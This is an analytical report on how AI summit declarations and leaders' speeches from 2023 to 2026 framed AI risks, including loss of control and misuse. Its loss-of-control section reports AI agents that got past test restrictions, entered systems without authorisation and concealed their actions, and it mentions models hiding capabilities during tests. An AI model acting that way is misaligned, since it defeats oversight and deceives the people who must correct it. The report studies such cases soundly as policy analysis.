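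The Seoul ministers and the New Delhi signatories both recommend reskilling, which is harder to classify because it could reflect concern about lost jobs. The ministers present it as a way to raise innovation and productivity, and the New Delhi signatories present it as part of "realizing the full promise of AI". Neither group describes workers being worse off, so the table lists the risk as "absent" for both.

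The row for falling behind is empty because the signatories could hardly warn that a rival might get ahead in a document the rival was also meant to sign. All four declarations include some wish for rules that leave room for innovation, but none includes such a warning. Anyone who studied only declarations would miss this risk, although it was central to Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris.

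Loss of control and misuse declined most in prominence after Seoul. Of the seven risks, only unequal access appears in every text. Environmental harm went from absent to framed, but its meaning narrowed. The Seoul ministers wrote of AI's "environmental footprint", while the New Delhi signatories wrote of its growing demands on energy, infrastructure and natural resources, which are a problem for electricity customers as much as for the climate.

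Word counts show the same history more roughly. The counts below include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude the title and the list of signatories.

| Text | Length in words | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Risk" per 1,000 words | "Safety" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | About 1,135 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Seoul leaders | About 680 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Seoul ministers | About 1,770 | 22 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
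| Paris | About 800 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| New Delhi | About 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Seoul leaders rank as the most concerned about safety by this measure, though they identified no particular danger. Of their eight uses of "safety", three are in the names of events or documents, such as the "AI Safety Summit", and three are in the summit's formula of "safety, innovation and inclusivity". One of the four uses in Paris is also in the name of the Bletchley summit. The count for "risk" fits the coding better, but it can also mislead, because "risk-based" describes a style of regulation, not a danger.

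### Two refusals in Paris and two signatures in New Delhi

The Paris text was close to final before any leader arrived at the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states opened a vote on endorsing it on 5 February, extended the deadline twice, and finished on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. The next day officials circulated the version for adoption, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with only a small change to the title. Leaders who disliked the text on 10 February could do little in the time left except refuse to endorse it.

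Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a *Times* report from the summit's first day that the United States had insisted on a statement with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If the report was right, the Americans got only the first of the three. The final text does not mention existential risk, but it has passages on energy and sustainability and several references to UN processes. The omission does not prove that the Americans had existential risk removed. By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the leaked copy that people at the summit were discussing that morning already made only a cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims.

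Britain, by contrast, officially complained that the statement did too little on national security and gave too little "practical clarity on global governance". Bologa's summary, which says the two countries refused to sign because the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security, combines the other government's complaint about innovation with Britain's complaint about security. The British complaint has some basis in the text, since the Paris statement omits the Seoul ministers' warnings about chemical and biological weapons.

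Others doubted that thin coverage of national security fully explained Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suggest, without inside evidence, that Britain wanted to align itself with Washington and already preferred a less precautionary approach to regulation than the EU's. But Britain and the United States both signed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which has even less on security than the Paris one. If thin coverage of security had been a sufficient reason to refuse in 2025, it should have been one in 2026 as well. Britain may have been willing to accept a vague text once it contained no requests and no claim to govern anything.

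The American signature is easier to understand. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, but suggests that the administration may still be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The declaration's wording supports this. "Voluntary" appears ten times in about 890 words, attached to almost every initiative, and the preamble adds respect for "national sovereignty". The declaration does not mention the United Nations or use the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "human rights". DFRLab noted that it also omits the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue due to open in Geneva five months later. The declaration therefore leaves out most of what the Americans reportedly objected to in Paris, and its remaining text on energy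 is about efficiency.

Wide agreement was possible because the text requires so little. Bologa calls the breadth deliberate, since the playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

### A retreat or a correction

Bologa sees a gradual retreat from safety across the summits, as governments stopped treating AI as a hazard to contain and came to treat it as an economic asset to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh reads Paris the same way. He reports that the organisers gave a back room to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment begun at Bletchley, while experts presented security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels elsewhere in the city.

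Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the same change. They saw the Paris statement as moving away from the rhetoric of existential threats, which was strongest at Bletchley, and towards concerns that many countries share, such as human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Writing for DFRLab, Konstantinos Komaitis made a similar argument about the New Delhi summit. He called India's emphasis on health, farming and education a useful corrective to a debate about existential risk and corporate competition, because AI affects billions of people through their access to services.

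Present harms did not consistently gain space as extreme risks lost it, which is what we would expect if the later declarations had corrected a narrow focus. The Paris declaration partly fits that reading, since it added jobs and treated the environment more fully than Bletchley's did. But only the Bletchley declaration, the supposedly narrow one, contains the word "bias". The New Delhi declaration dropped jobs again, and Komaitis himself regretted that its signatories had no concrete mechanisms against bias, surveillance or labour displacement. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the other side of the argument, had also found discussion of current harms "notably muted" in Paris. In New Delhi, the correction reading fits only unequal access, which was already in every earlier declaration.

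The wording of the declarations better fits the reading that governments retreated on risk, but it doesn't show everything governments do. Of the 27 countries whose ministers warned in Seoul about models that evade oversight, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list of New Delhi endorsers. It is unlikely that those 25 governments examined the evidence and changed their minds within 21 months. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, presented its new edition in New Delhi, and Brookings found that the international network of safety institutes was still meeting.

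Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued in 2025 against putting extreme risks, social harms and faster adoption back into one declaration. He thought a summit that tried to cover them all would produce watered-down results on each, and that security needed its own channel. Something like that separate channel appeared in September 2026, when the Call for Control, a declaration led by Finland and Norway outside the summit series, brought loss of control back into a joint text.

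## Loss of control

Loss of control disappeared from the summit declarations after the Seoul ministers' statement of May 2024 and did not reappear in a joint text until September 2026. Leaders' speeches followed roughly the same pattern, with more exceptions. In 2023 the few leaders who raised the subject mostly described a remote catastrophe that experts feared, while in 2026 those who raised it pointed to recent actions by AI systems and to AI that builds better AI.

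### What researchers mean by it

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct ...". The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. Because of the word "reliably", the definition includes an AI system that obeys on most days and resists on others.

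Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, distinguished loss of control from misuse and accidents when he told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that frontier AI's main risks were "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". Misadventure is an accident, such as when a chatbot invents a medical fact or writes faulty code and someone gets hurt. An engineer who finds the fault can fix it or switch the system off. In a loss of control, at least one system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining it can be very expensive, according to ASIS International's summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The two are easy to confuse because the report classes both as malfunctions.

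In a case of misuse, the AI remains under control, but the person controlling it intends harm. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because a person can deliberately build a system that is hard to stop, either to do damage or to protect it from interference. The House of Lords Library counts such a system as a route to loss of control, and a coder should label it as misuse too.

Misalignment, Dowden's last item, means that an AI system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intend. It can lead to loss of control but is not enough on its own. According to Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, people lose control only when a system has a goal they did not intend, is capable of pursuing it, and operates in surroundings that leave it free to do so. For example, a misaligned chatbot with no access to other computers cannot escape human control.

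The House of Lords Library, drawing on the first International AI Safety Report, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people lose control because decisions become too fast or complicated to check, staff trust the software too much, or companies automate more than they can supervise because their competitors do. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control themselves, for example by hiding their capabilities during a test.

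*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the testing organisation Apollo Research, sorts loss-of-control events by severity. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the threshold that American agencies use for a national-level event. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The paper also covers worse cases. So when two leaders warn about losing control of AI, one may mean a brief security incident at a company and the other the end of human government.

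Speakers can call for "human oversight" as a remedy or a principle without fearing that machines will disobey. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not software, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker who wants a human judge in every court or a doctor behind every diagnosis is making the same kind of point. Such a remark belongs under loss of control only if the speaker also implies that AI might act against people's wishes or that people might be unable to step in.

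Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed existing systems could not undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need to do so. The experts disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

### 2023: a catastrophe that experts feared

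In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September, including the words "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." She also said that AI was developing faster than even its makers had expected. Von der Leyen heads the EU's executive, not a national government, but she attends the summits alongside prime ministers.

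Von der Leyen's proposals were mild compared with the warning she quoted. She wanted guardrails modelled on the EU's AI Act and a scientific panel on AI like the one that assesses climate research, and she offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. She never explained how AI might cause an extinction, and neither had the people she was quoting. Their sentence could cover a terrorist using an engineered virus as well as an AI that escapes human control. It is therefore safer to code the passage as a general extreme-risk frame, with loss of control marked "implied".

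At the UN a week later, Biden promised to make sure "we govern this technology — not the other way around". Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, listed lost jobs, crime and wars fought with AI, then warned of what he called perhaps an even greater threat, that self-taught machines could one day control humans. Dowden told the Assembly that the creators of frontier AI could not explain their systems' actions or predict what the systems would do next.

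Rishi Sunak gave the subject its longest treatment that year. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street in the spring. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said.

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London. His list of dangers began with misuse (chemical and biological weapons that are easier to make, terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud, and child sexual abuse) and ended with loss of control. "In the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of system that people call superintelligence. He then quoted the same extinction statement as von der Leyen, but immediately added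 that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" and that some experts thought it would never happen.

He still argued for acting, because the consequences of losing control of AI would be incredibly serious and a low probability did not justify ignoring them. He also argued that leaders had a duty to listen because many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He did not cite any event as evidence, and could hardly have done so in 2023.

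To improve understanding of the danger, Sunak announced the safety institute and proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of the science. He declined to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. The British government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, described the danger just as carefully, attributing to "some experts" the concern that humanity could lose control of advanced systems, with consequences that might be catastrophic and permanent.

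When the summit closed on 2 November, Sunak said its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He was referring mainly to an agreement that governments and companies would test new models together before release, so that developers would no longer be the only ones checking their own models. Asked about the danger, he again cited AI developers, who had compared it to pandemics and nuclear war, and repeated that he didn't want to alarm anyone.

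Sunak covered all four parts of a frame. He named a problem, judged it and proposed remedies, but he gave the cause in a single word, "superintelligence". Apart from Netanyahu and Dowden, the leaders of 2023 mostly relayed other people's fears about loss of control. Because they had never quite committed themselves to the subject, it was easy to leave out of later speeches.

### Paris to New Delhi: a quiet period with exceptions

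In Paris in February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice president, opened by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and the summit's co-chair, did raise the old fear in his opening address. "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," he said, then reassured the audience that only humans held the key to humanity's future. Here again the speaker attributed the worry to other people, and he proposed no remedy beyond a sense of responsibility.

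The exceptions at the UN in September 2025 varied in strength. President Trump told the General Assembly that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous. The danger he discussed was biological weapons, and he wanted AI to help enforce the ban on them. President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea addressed loss of control more clearly. Chairing a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September, he borrowed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub. Lee said it could grow up to devour us, or turn out like the friendly tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. Despite the joke, the comparison describes a risk of losing control, because the cub is harmless now but will become stronger than its keepers, and what happens then depends on how they raise it.

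British ministers and officials continued to use more exact language than their prime minister. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament in 2025 that the country had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. In October Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, said publicly that future AI systems might "evade human oversight and control", but added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Early in 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the technology department defined loss of control. Narayan, a junior minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many experts took the possibility seriously.

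None of these people was a leader speaking at a summit, but British officials were by then testing models for exactly this danger.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Modi asked for freedom for AI and for humans to stay in command. He compared the technology to satellite navigation, which suggests a route while the driver decides where to turn. He wanted human oversight, but did not suggest that people might lose control of AI. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came closer to discussing that risk. According to the Dhaka Tribune's *UN touts panel for human control of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026), he said that the new scientific panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", which implies that it is not one yet. He also asked for "less hype, less fear".

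### The Call for Control

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its first report, published on 1 July, that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, highlighted the panel's blunter finding that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control. Around the same time, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, got past the restrictions of a test and entered computer systems without permission.

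The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on these events for a second document, a brief it released on Monday 21 September, as world leaders began to gather in New York. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's summary of the brief, notes that no person directed the agents' individual steps and that the agents tried to hide some of what they did. Bengio said that all three of his conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

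The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it made no recommendations. It wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The panel also cautioned that engineers' success in stopping these agents is no evidence that they could stop more capable ones.

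The leaders of Norway and Finland released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on the same day. It has fewer than 300 words before the signatories' names. After a sentence on AI's benefits, the signatories state that rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks "if not appropriately managed". Their first reason is that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited weaknesses and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their second is that leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outrun people's ability to manage the risks. From this they draw the principle that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

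Three demands follow:

1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
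3. UN member states should build on what exists and explore a new international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The last of these is the boldest, though a promise to "explore" is a weak commitment. Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, signed the Call. He had told the General Assembly in 2023 that Spain would like to host a future international AI agency.

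Two press summaries of the signatories' text need correcting. AsiaOne said the signatories feared models going "rogue", a word they did not use. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported for Fortune that they had urged "binding" safety measures. The signatories did use the word "mandatory", but in a request to companies, which cannot bind one another by law, and they did not announce any legislation.

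Counts of the signatories also vary. On 21 September 2026 the list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports 22 countries, which looks like a count of the names. Heads of state or government signed for 17 countries, and foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remained open to new signatories, so later totals may be higher.

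Eleven of the 20 countries are in northern, western or eastern Europe, and the rest include Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Half of the 20 had been at Bletchley. The United States and China did not sign. Japan, Brazil and the four hosts of the AI summit series (Britain, South Korea, France and India) had not signed by that date either. The governments that had done the most work on international AI talks were missing from the first joint text in over two years to warn about losing control of AI.

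Campaigners thought the Call too weak. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. He welcomed the mood but asked for licences, liability for companies and their executives, and a halt to the most dangerous work, "in particular recursive self-improvement". A week later, his colleague Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies*, focusing on the signatories' omission of recursive self-improvement.

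The Call's signatories also differ with Aguirre about the cause. In the Call, "capable AI systems" circumvent safeguards and exploit weaknesses, whereas in Aguirre's statement companies "have already lost control of their products". The difference matters in Entman's terms because whoever causes the problem is the natural target of the remedy. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint about the UN panel's July report, arguing that its definition of AI avoided any reference to the people who develop and train the models. The Call's diagnosis is open to the same criticism, although its first demand is addressed to companies.

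### Trump's "globalist scheme" and the climate comparison

In his last address to the opening of the General Debate, on 22 September, Guterres warned about AI agents "going rogue", as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported, and asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging risks. The same day, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil warned against technology without rules, transparency or ethical boundaries, and wanted to regulate the big technology companies. His warning about AI concerns the unchecked power of companies, not a machine that people can't stop, so it would be wrong to label it loss of control.

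Aguirre lists Emmanuel Macron and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, among those who pressed for stronger controls. Stubb's framing is clear, since he had led the Call. The best evidence of Macron's is the Security Council session that France organised for the next day on the malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models, though France had not signed a statement about that danger.

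Donald Trump took the opposite view. Ten days before Trump's speech, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him. Trump answered on his social network that the threat to humanity's existence was a "hoax". In a post quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

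In New York, Trump said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports his reasoning that the critics of AI were "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years, and that nobody was dead. He also said that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that whoever mastered it first would win.

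This argument is about track records. If the people who predict disaster have been wrong before, one should discount what they predict now. That rule is reasonable, and leaders regularly apply it to economists, but here it fails on the facts. Kovac calls the claim about climate change false, and Roytburg makes the same point about a warming atmosphere. The "12 years" come from a 2018 report by the UN's climate scientists, who calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5 degrees. Campaigners and politicians shortened this deadline for cutting emissions into something more alarming, and Trump refuted that version.

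The best-known warnings of September 2026 came from the heads of the companies that build AI, who are among those with the most to lose from a slowdown. A sceptic can reply that such warnings also make their products sound powerful. In a letter that AJ Bell reported, Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, noted that some people dismissed the warnings as "marketing hype" before a sale of shares, but he wanted a treaty either way. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia and also has a product to sell, called the fears overblown.

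The better reply doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The signatories of the Call based their case partly on incidents that had already happened, and those remain on record whoever is right about the climate. But the incidents don't settle whether failures that engineers could stop are a guide to failures they couldn't stop. The UN panel left that question open, and a president who wanted to argue with the Call on its merits could have raised it.

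Trump was also less dismissive than the headlines suggested. In the same speech he called AI amazing but added that "we have to be careful", and he said his administration would watch it through the Department of Justice. In early November, after setting up a task force on AI, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Bloomberg quoted him on 19 November telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

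So his tone on guardrails softened between September and November, but his description of the danger hardly changed. He never explained what the "bad elements" were, and none of these remarks is about a system that people cannot stop. The September post and speech count as a denial of the risk, and the November remarks count as mentions of an unspecified risk.

### China: "controllable" AI

Xi Jinping committed China to a principle of human control in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In its published text, China asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The Call used nearly the same wording three years later. The initiative proposes this remedy without explaining how control might fail, so the danger is only implied.

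The Chinese vocabulary makes later speeches hard to classify. When Xi addressed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, he called for the technology to be safe, reliable and *kekong* ("controllable"), and for computer hardware and software to be *zizhu kekong*, usually translated as "independent and controllable". The second phrase means that no American supplier should be able to cut China off. A keyword search for *kekong* would therefore wrongly count a policy on microchips as a reference to loss of control.

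In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

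The party controls what *Qiushi* prints, and officials read it for guidance, so it is now at least acceptable in Beijing to describe this danger in public as something that has begun. However, the essay is not a leader's speech, and China had not signed the Call.

### Burnham and self-improving AI

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee of senior MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published that afternoon, he names the cause as AI "systems that could build themselves without human control", or recursive self-improvement.

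In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing a better one, which then designs a better one still. He writes that the idea seemed abstract and futuristic until recently, but AI companies are now starting to pursue it, although nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. Self-improvement isn't the same as loss of control. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) notes that crossing the threshold into self-improvement is not dangerous in itself, and that humans at OpenAI still direct the experiments that AI systems run.

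Self-improvement could lead to loss of control because each round can leave people less involved in the work. If AI writes the code, chooses the experiments and trains its successor, staff check less of what it does and must rely on safety methods they tested on a weaker model. A company that stops to check more carefully may lose ground to one that doesn't. These are the conditions for passive loss of control, and they also give a misaligned system more opportunities for the active kind. Burnham said AI could come to improve itself in ways that "we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control".

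Much of this came from a letter by the British safety institute, now the AI Security Institute. The letter was dated 29 November, and Burnham had it published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Their central judgement, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they prefaced with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain".

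They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the institute's measurements of the length of cyber task that AI could complete alone. That length had been doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, or growing more than fivefold a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. These measurements show how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks, but they do not show that any system is likely to resist its operators.

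Burnham conveyed the uncertainty fairly when he spoke to the committee. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he read out the directors' sentence with its qualification and said that it was not "all doom". The press statement mentions the tipping point but omits "highly uncertain".

He asked for international agreement on four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

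The first guardrail turns the concern about loss of control into a requirement, and the second and third are ways to verify that it is met. The fourth addresses misuse. Burnham's evidence also mixed the two risks. He cited a recent attack on Britain's welfare department, which he said AI tools had enabled. If criminals used those tools, the attack supports his case for better defences but does little to support his warning about machines that nobody controls.

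His list overlaps a good deal with the Call's demands for testing, independent evaluation and shared incident reports. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency, which would end with a leaders' summit in November 2027. He did not ask for a new international institution.

| | Sunak, October 2023 | Call for Control, September 2026 | Burnham, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
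| How people might lose control | Through "superintelligence" | Development outruns the ability to manage risks | AI builds its successors with little or no human involvement |
| Evidence offered | Warnings from experts and developers | Recent incidents, plus warnings from scientists and executives | The institute's letter and talks with company heads |
| How likely | "Most unlikely" | No estimate; "serious risks" | Approaching a tipping point; his advisers "highly uncertain" |
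| When | No date | Already visible in part | Possibly soon |
| Remedy | Research, a safety institute, no rush to regulate | Testing, shared standards, perhaps a new institution | Four guardrails in a G20 compact |

Sunak and Burnham both took advice from the heads of the same three companies, though Burnham had spoken to only two of them and arranged to speak to the third. Sunak treated uncertainty as a reason to learn more before making rules, but the institute's directors gave Burnham a reason not to wait, which was that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If they are right, a government that insists on proof will get it too late, but if they are wrong, a government that acts without proof will have slowed a useful technology because of a forecast, which is what Trump says he fears.

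Leaders holding the two positions will first meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Burnham has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before then.

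## Misuse and security

Burnham's fourth guardrail, keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors", is about misuse. At least one leader has warned about misuse every year since 2023, but several of the harms leaders named at first have disappeared from their joint texts.

### Who does the harm

Misuse requires a person who intends the harm, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot imitate a bank. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system nobody told it to enter falls under loss of control.

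A state's own military use of AI is harder to classify. Armies use weapons to do harm on purpose, so a literal reading of the definition would cover all of them, but leaders reserve "misuse" for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, given at the American embassy in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Harris (2023) warned that people could use AI to carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. Later in the same speech, she announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment to the responsible use of military AI, which includes legal reviews and respect for the laws of war. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) gives the number as 31.

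Coders therefore need a separate label, "military use", for what speakers say about their own forces, and should use "misuse" only when a speaker condemns the people holding the weapon. The same drone can then get different labels in two speeches, depending on whose it is, which is awkward but reflects how leaders speak.

### 2023 and 2024: from biological weapons to elections

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society, Sunak (2023) covered most misuse and security risks. Besides the weapons, terrorism and crimes already described, he listed disinformation among the things criminals could do with AI, and he published an assessment by the intelligence agencies to support his warnings.

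Harris was more alarming. She said that people often call AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons "existential threats" because they could endanger humanity's existence. Both are misuse, so coding every use of "existential" as loss of control would mislabel her speech. She then asked whether other harms were also existential for their victims. One of her examples, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI), is both misuse and a present harm.

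At the end of the summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, separated three kinds of risk: "social harms like bias and misinformation", misuse by bad actors, and losing control of AI. A week earlier he had listed disinformation among crimes. The two statements are compatible because misinformation can be an honest mistake while disinformation is deliberate, but listeners rarely know which one a speaker means.

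In their statement the following May, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wrote about the danger of chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors. They linked this danger to existing law, including the treaties that ban both kinds of weapon and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep them from such groups.

By September 2024 the emphasis at the UN had moved to elections. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, reports that President Biden, Greek prime minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis and Peru's foreign minister, Elmer Schialer, all warned that AI could weaken elections or public trust by producing false information quickly. Biden spoke six weeks before the US presidential election. Mitsotakis said AI could become a "weapon of control in an uncertain world order".

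### What persisted after 2024

Officials continued to warn about cyberattacks. In spring 2025, after attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods, the British minister Pat McFadden said that AI would increase the number and sophistication of attacks, according to Reuters' *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says*. At the UN that September, Latvia and Costa Rica raised the misuse of AI to spread disinformation or attack critical infrastructure. It is unclear which country raised which risk, because Digital Watch Observatory's partly machine-written highlights combine the two speeches in one entry.

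Election interference received less attention as an AI risk. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the pledge to protect elections that leading AI companies signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference expired at the end of that year, and that nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it. Leaders still complained about false information. In the 2025 UN debate, Serbia's speaker said false information was targeting elections, but blamed digital platforms and did not single out AI.

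Biological weapons almost disappeared from joint texts. The code of conduct from the G7's 2023 Hiroshima process asked developers to test for biological threats, but Kraus found no mention of these threats or deepfake fraud in the AI statement that G7 leaders issued at Kananaskis in June 2025. The major exception among speeches was President Trump's at the UN that September, in which biological weapons were the only AI danger he discussed.

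In the table, "joint texts" means the Paris, Kananaskis and New Delhi texts of 2025 and 2026.

| Harm | Who named it, 2023–2024 | Who named it, 2025–2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Britain, United States, Bletchley signatories | Latvia and Costa Rica at the UN, Britain | Persisted |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Britain, United States, Seoul ministers | United States at the UN (biological only) | Gone from joint texts |
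| Terrorism | Britain; Seoul ministers, as "non-state actors" | No joint text | Thinned out |
| Fraud | Britain | No joint text | Thinned out |
| Deepfakes | United States, Chile | India in Paris | Gone from joint texts |
| AI in elections | United States, Greece, Peru | No joint text | Thinned out, though general complaints about disinformation continued |

### Why leaders find this risk easy to keep

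A leader who warns about misuse can blame the person who misuses AI. Sunak said terrorists could "use" AI and criminals could "exploit" it, and he accused no AI company in either sentence. The leader can also refer the problem to police forces, intelligence agencies and defence ministries, which exist to deal with such people. Sunak argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. By contrast, the leaders who signed the Call for Control in 2026 had to suggest exploring a new international institution.

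A leader can warn about the misuse of AI without doubting the technology, and can announce more funding for AI in the same speech. At the UN in 2025, Trump named AI as a danger but also wanted to use it to enforce the ban on biological weapons. In the same debate, Croatia and Cyprus said that AI could strengthen defences but that hostile actors could misuse it.

Some leaders discuss misuse without describing an adversary. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, delivered at Bletchley, von der Leyen (2023) wanted every significant incident caused by "errors or misuse" to go through one reporting system, as in aviation, where airlines publish their mistakes and follow them up. She treated AI as a product that needs regulating, and her scheme made little distinction between accidents and deliberate harm.

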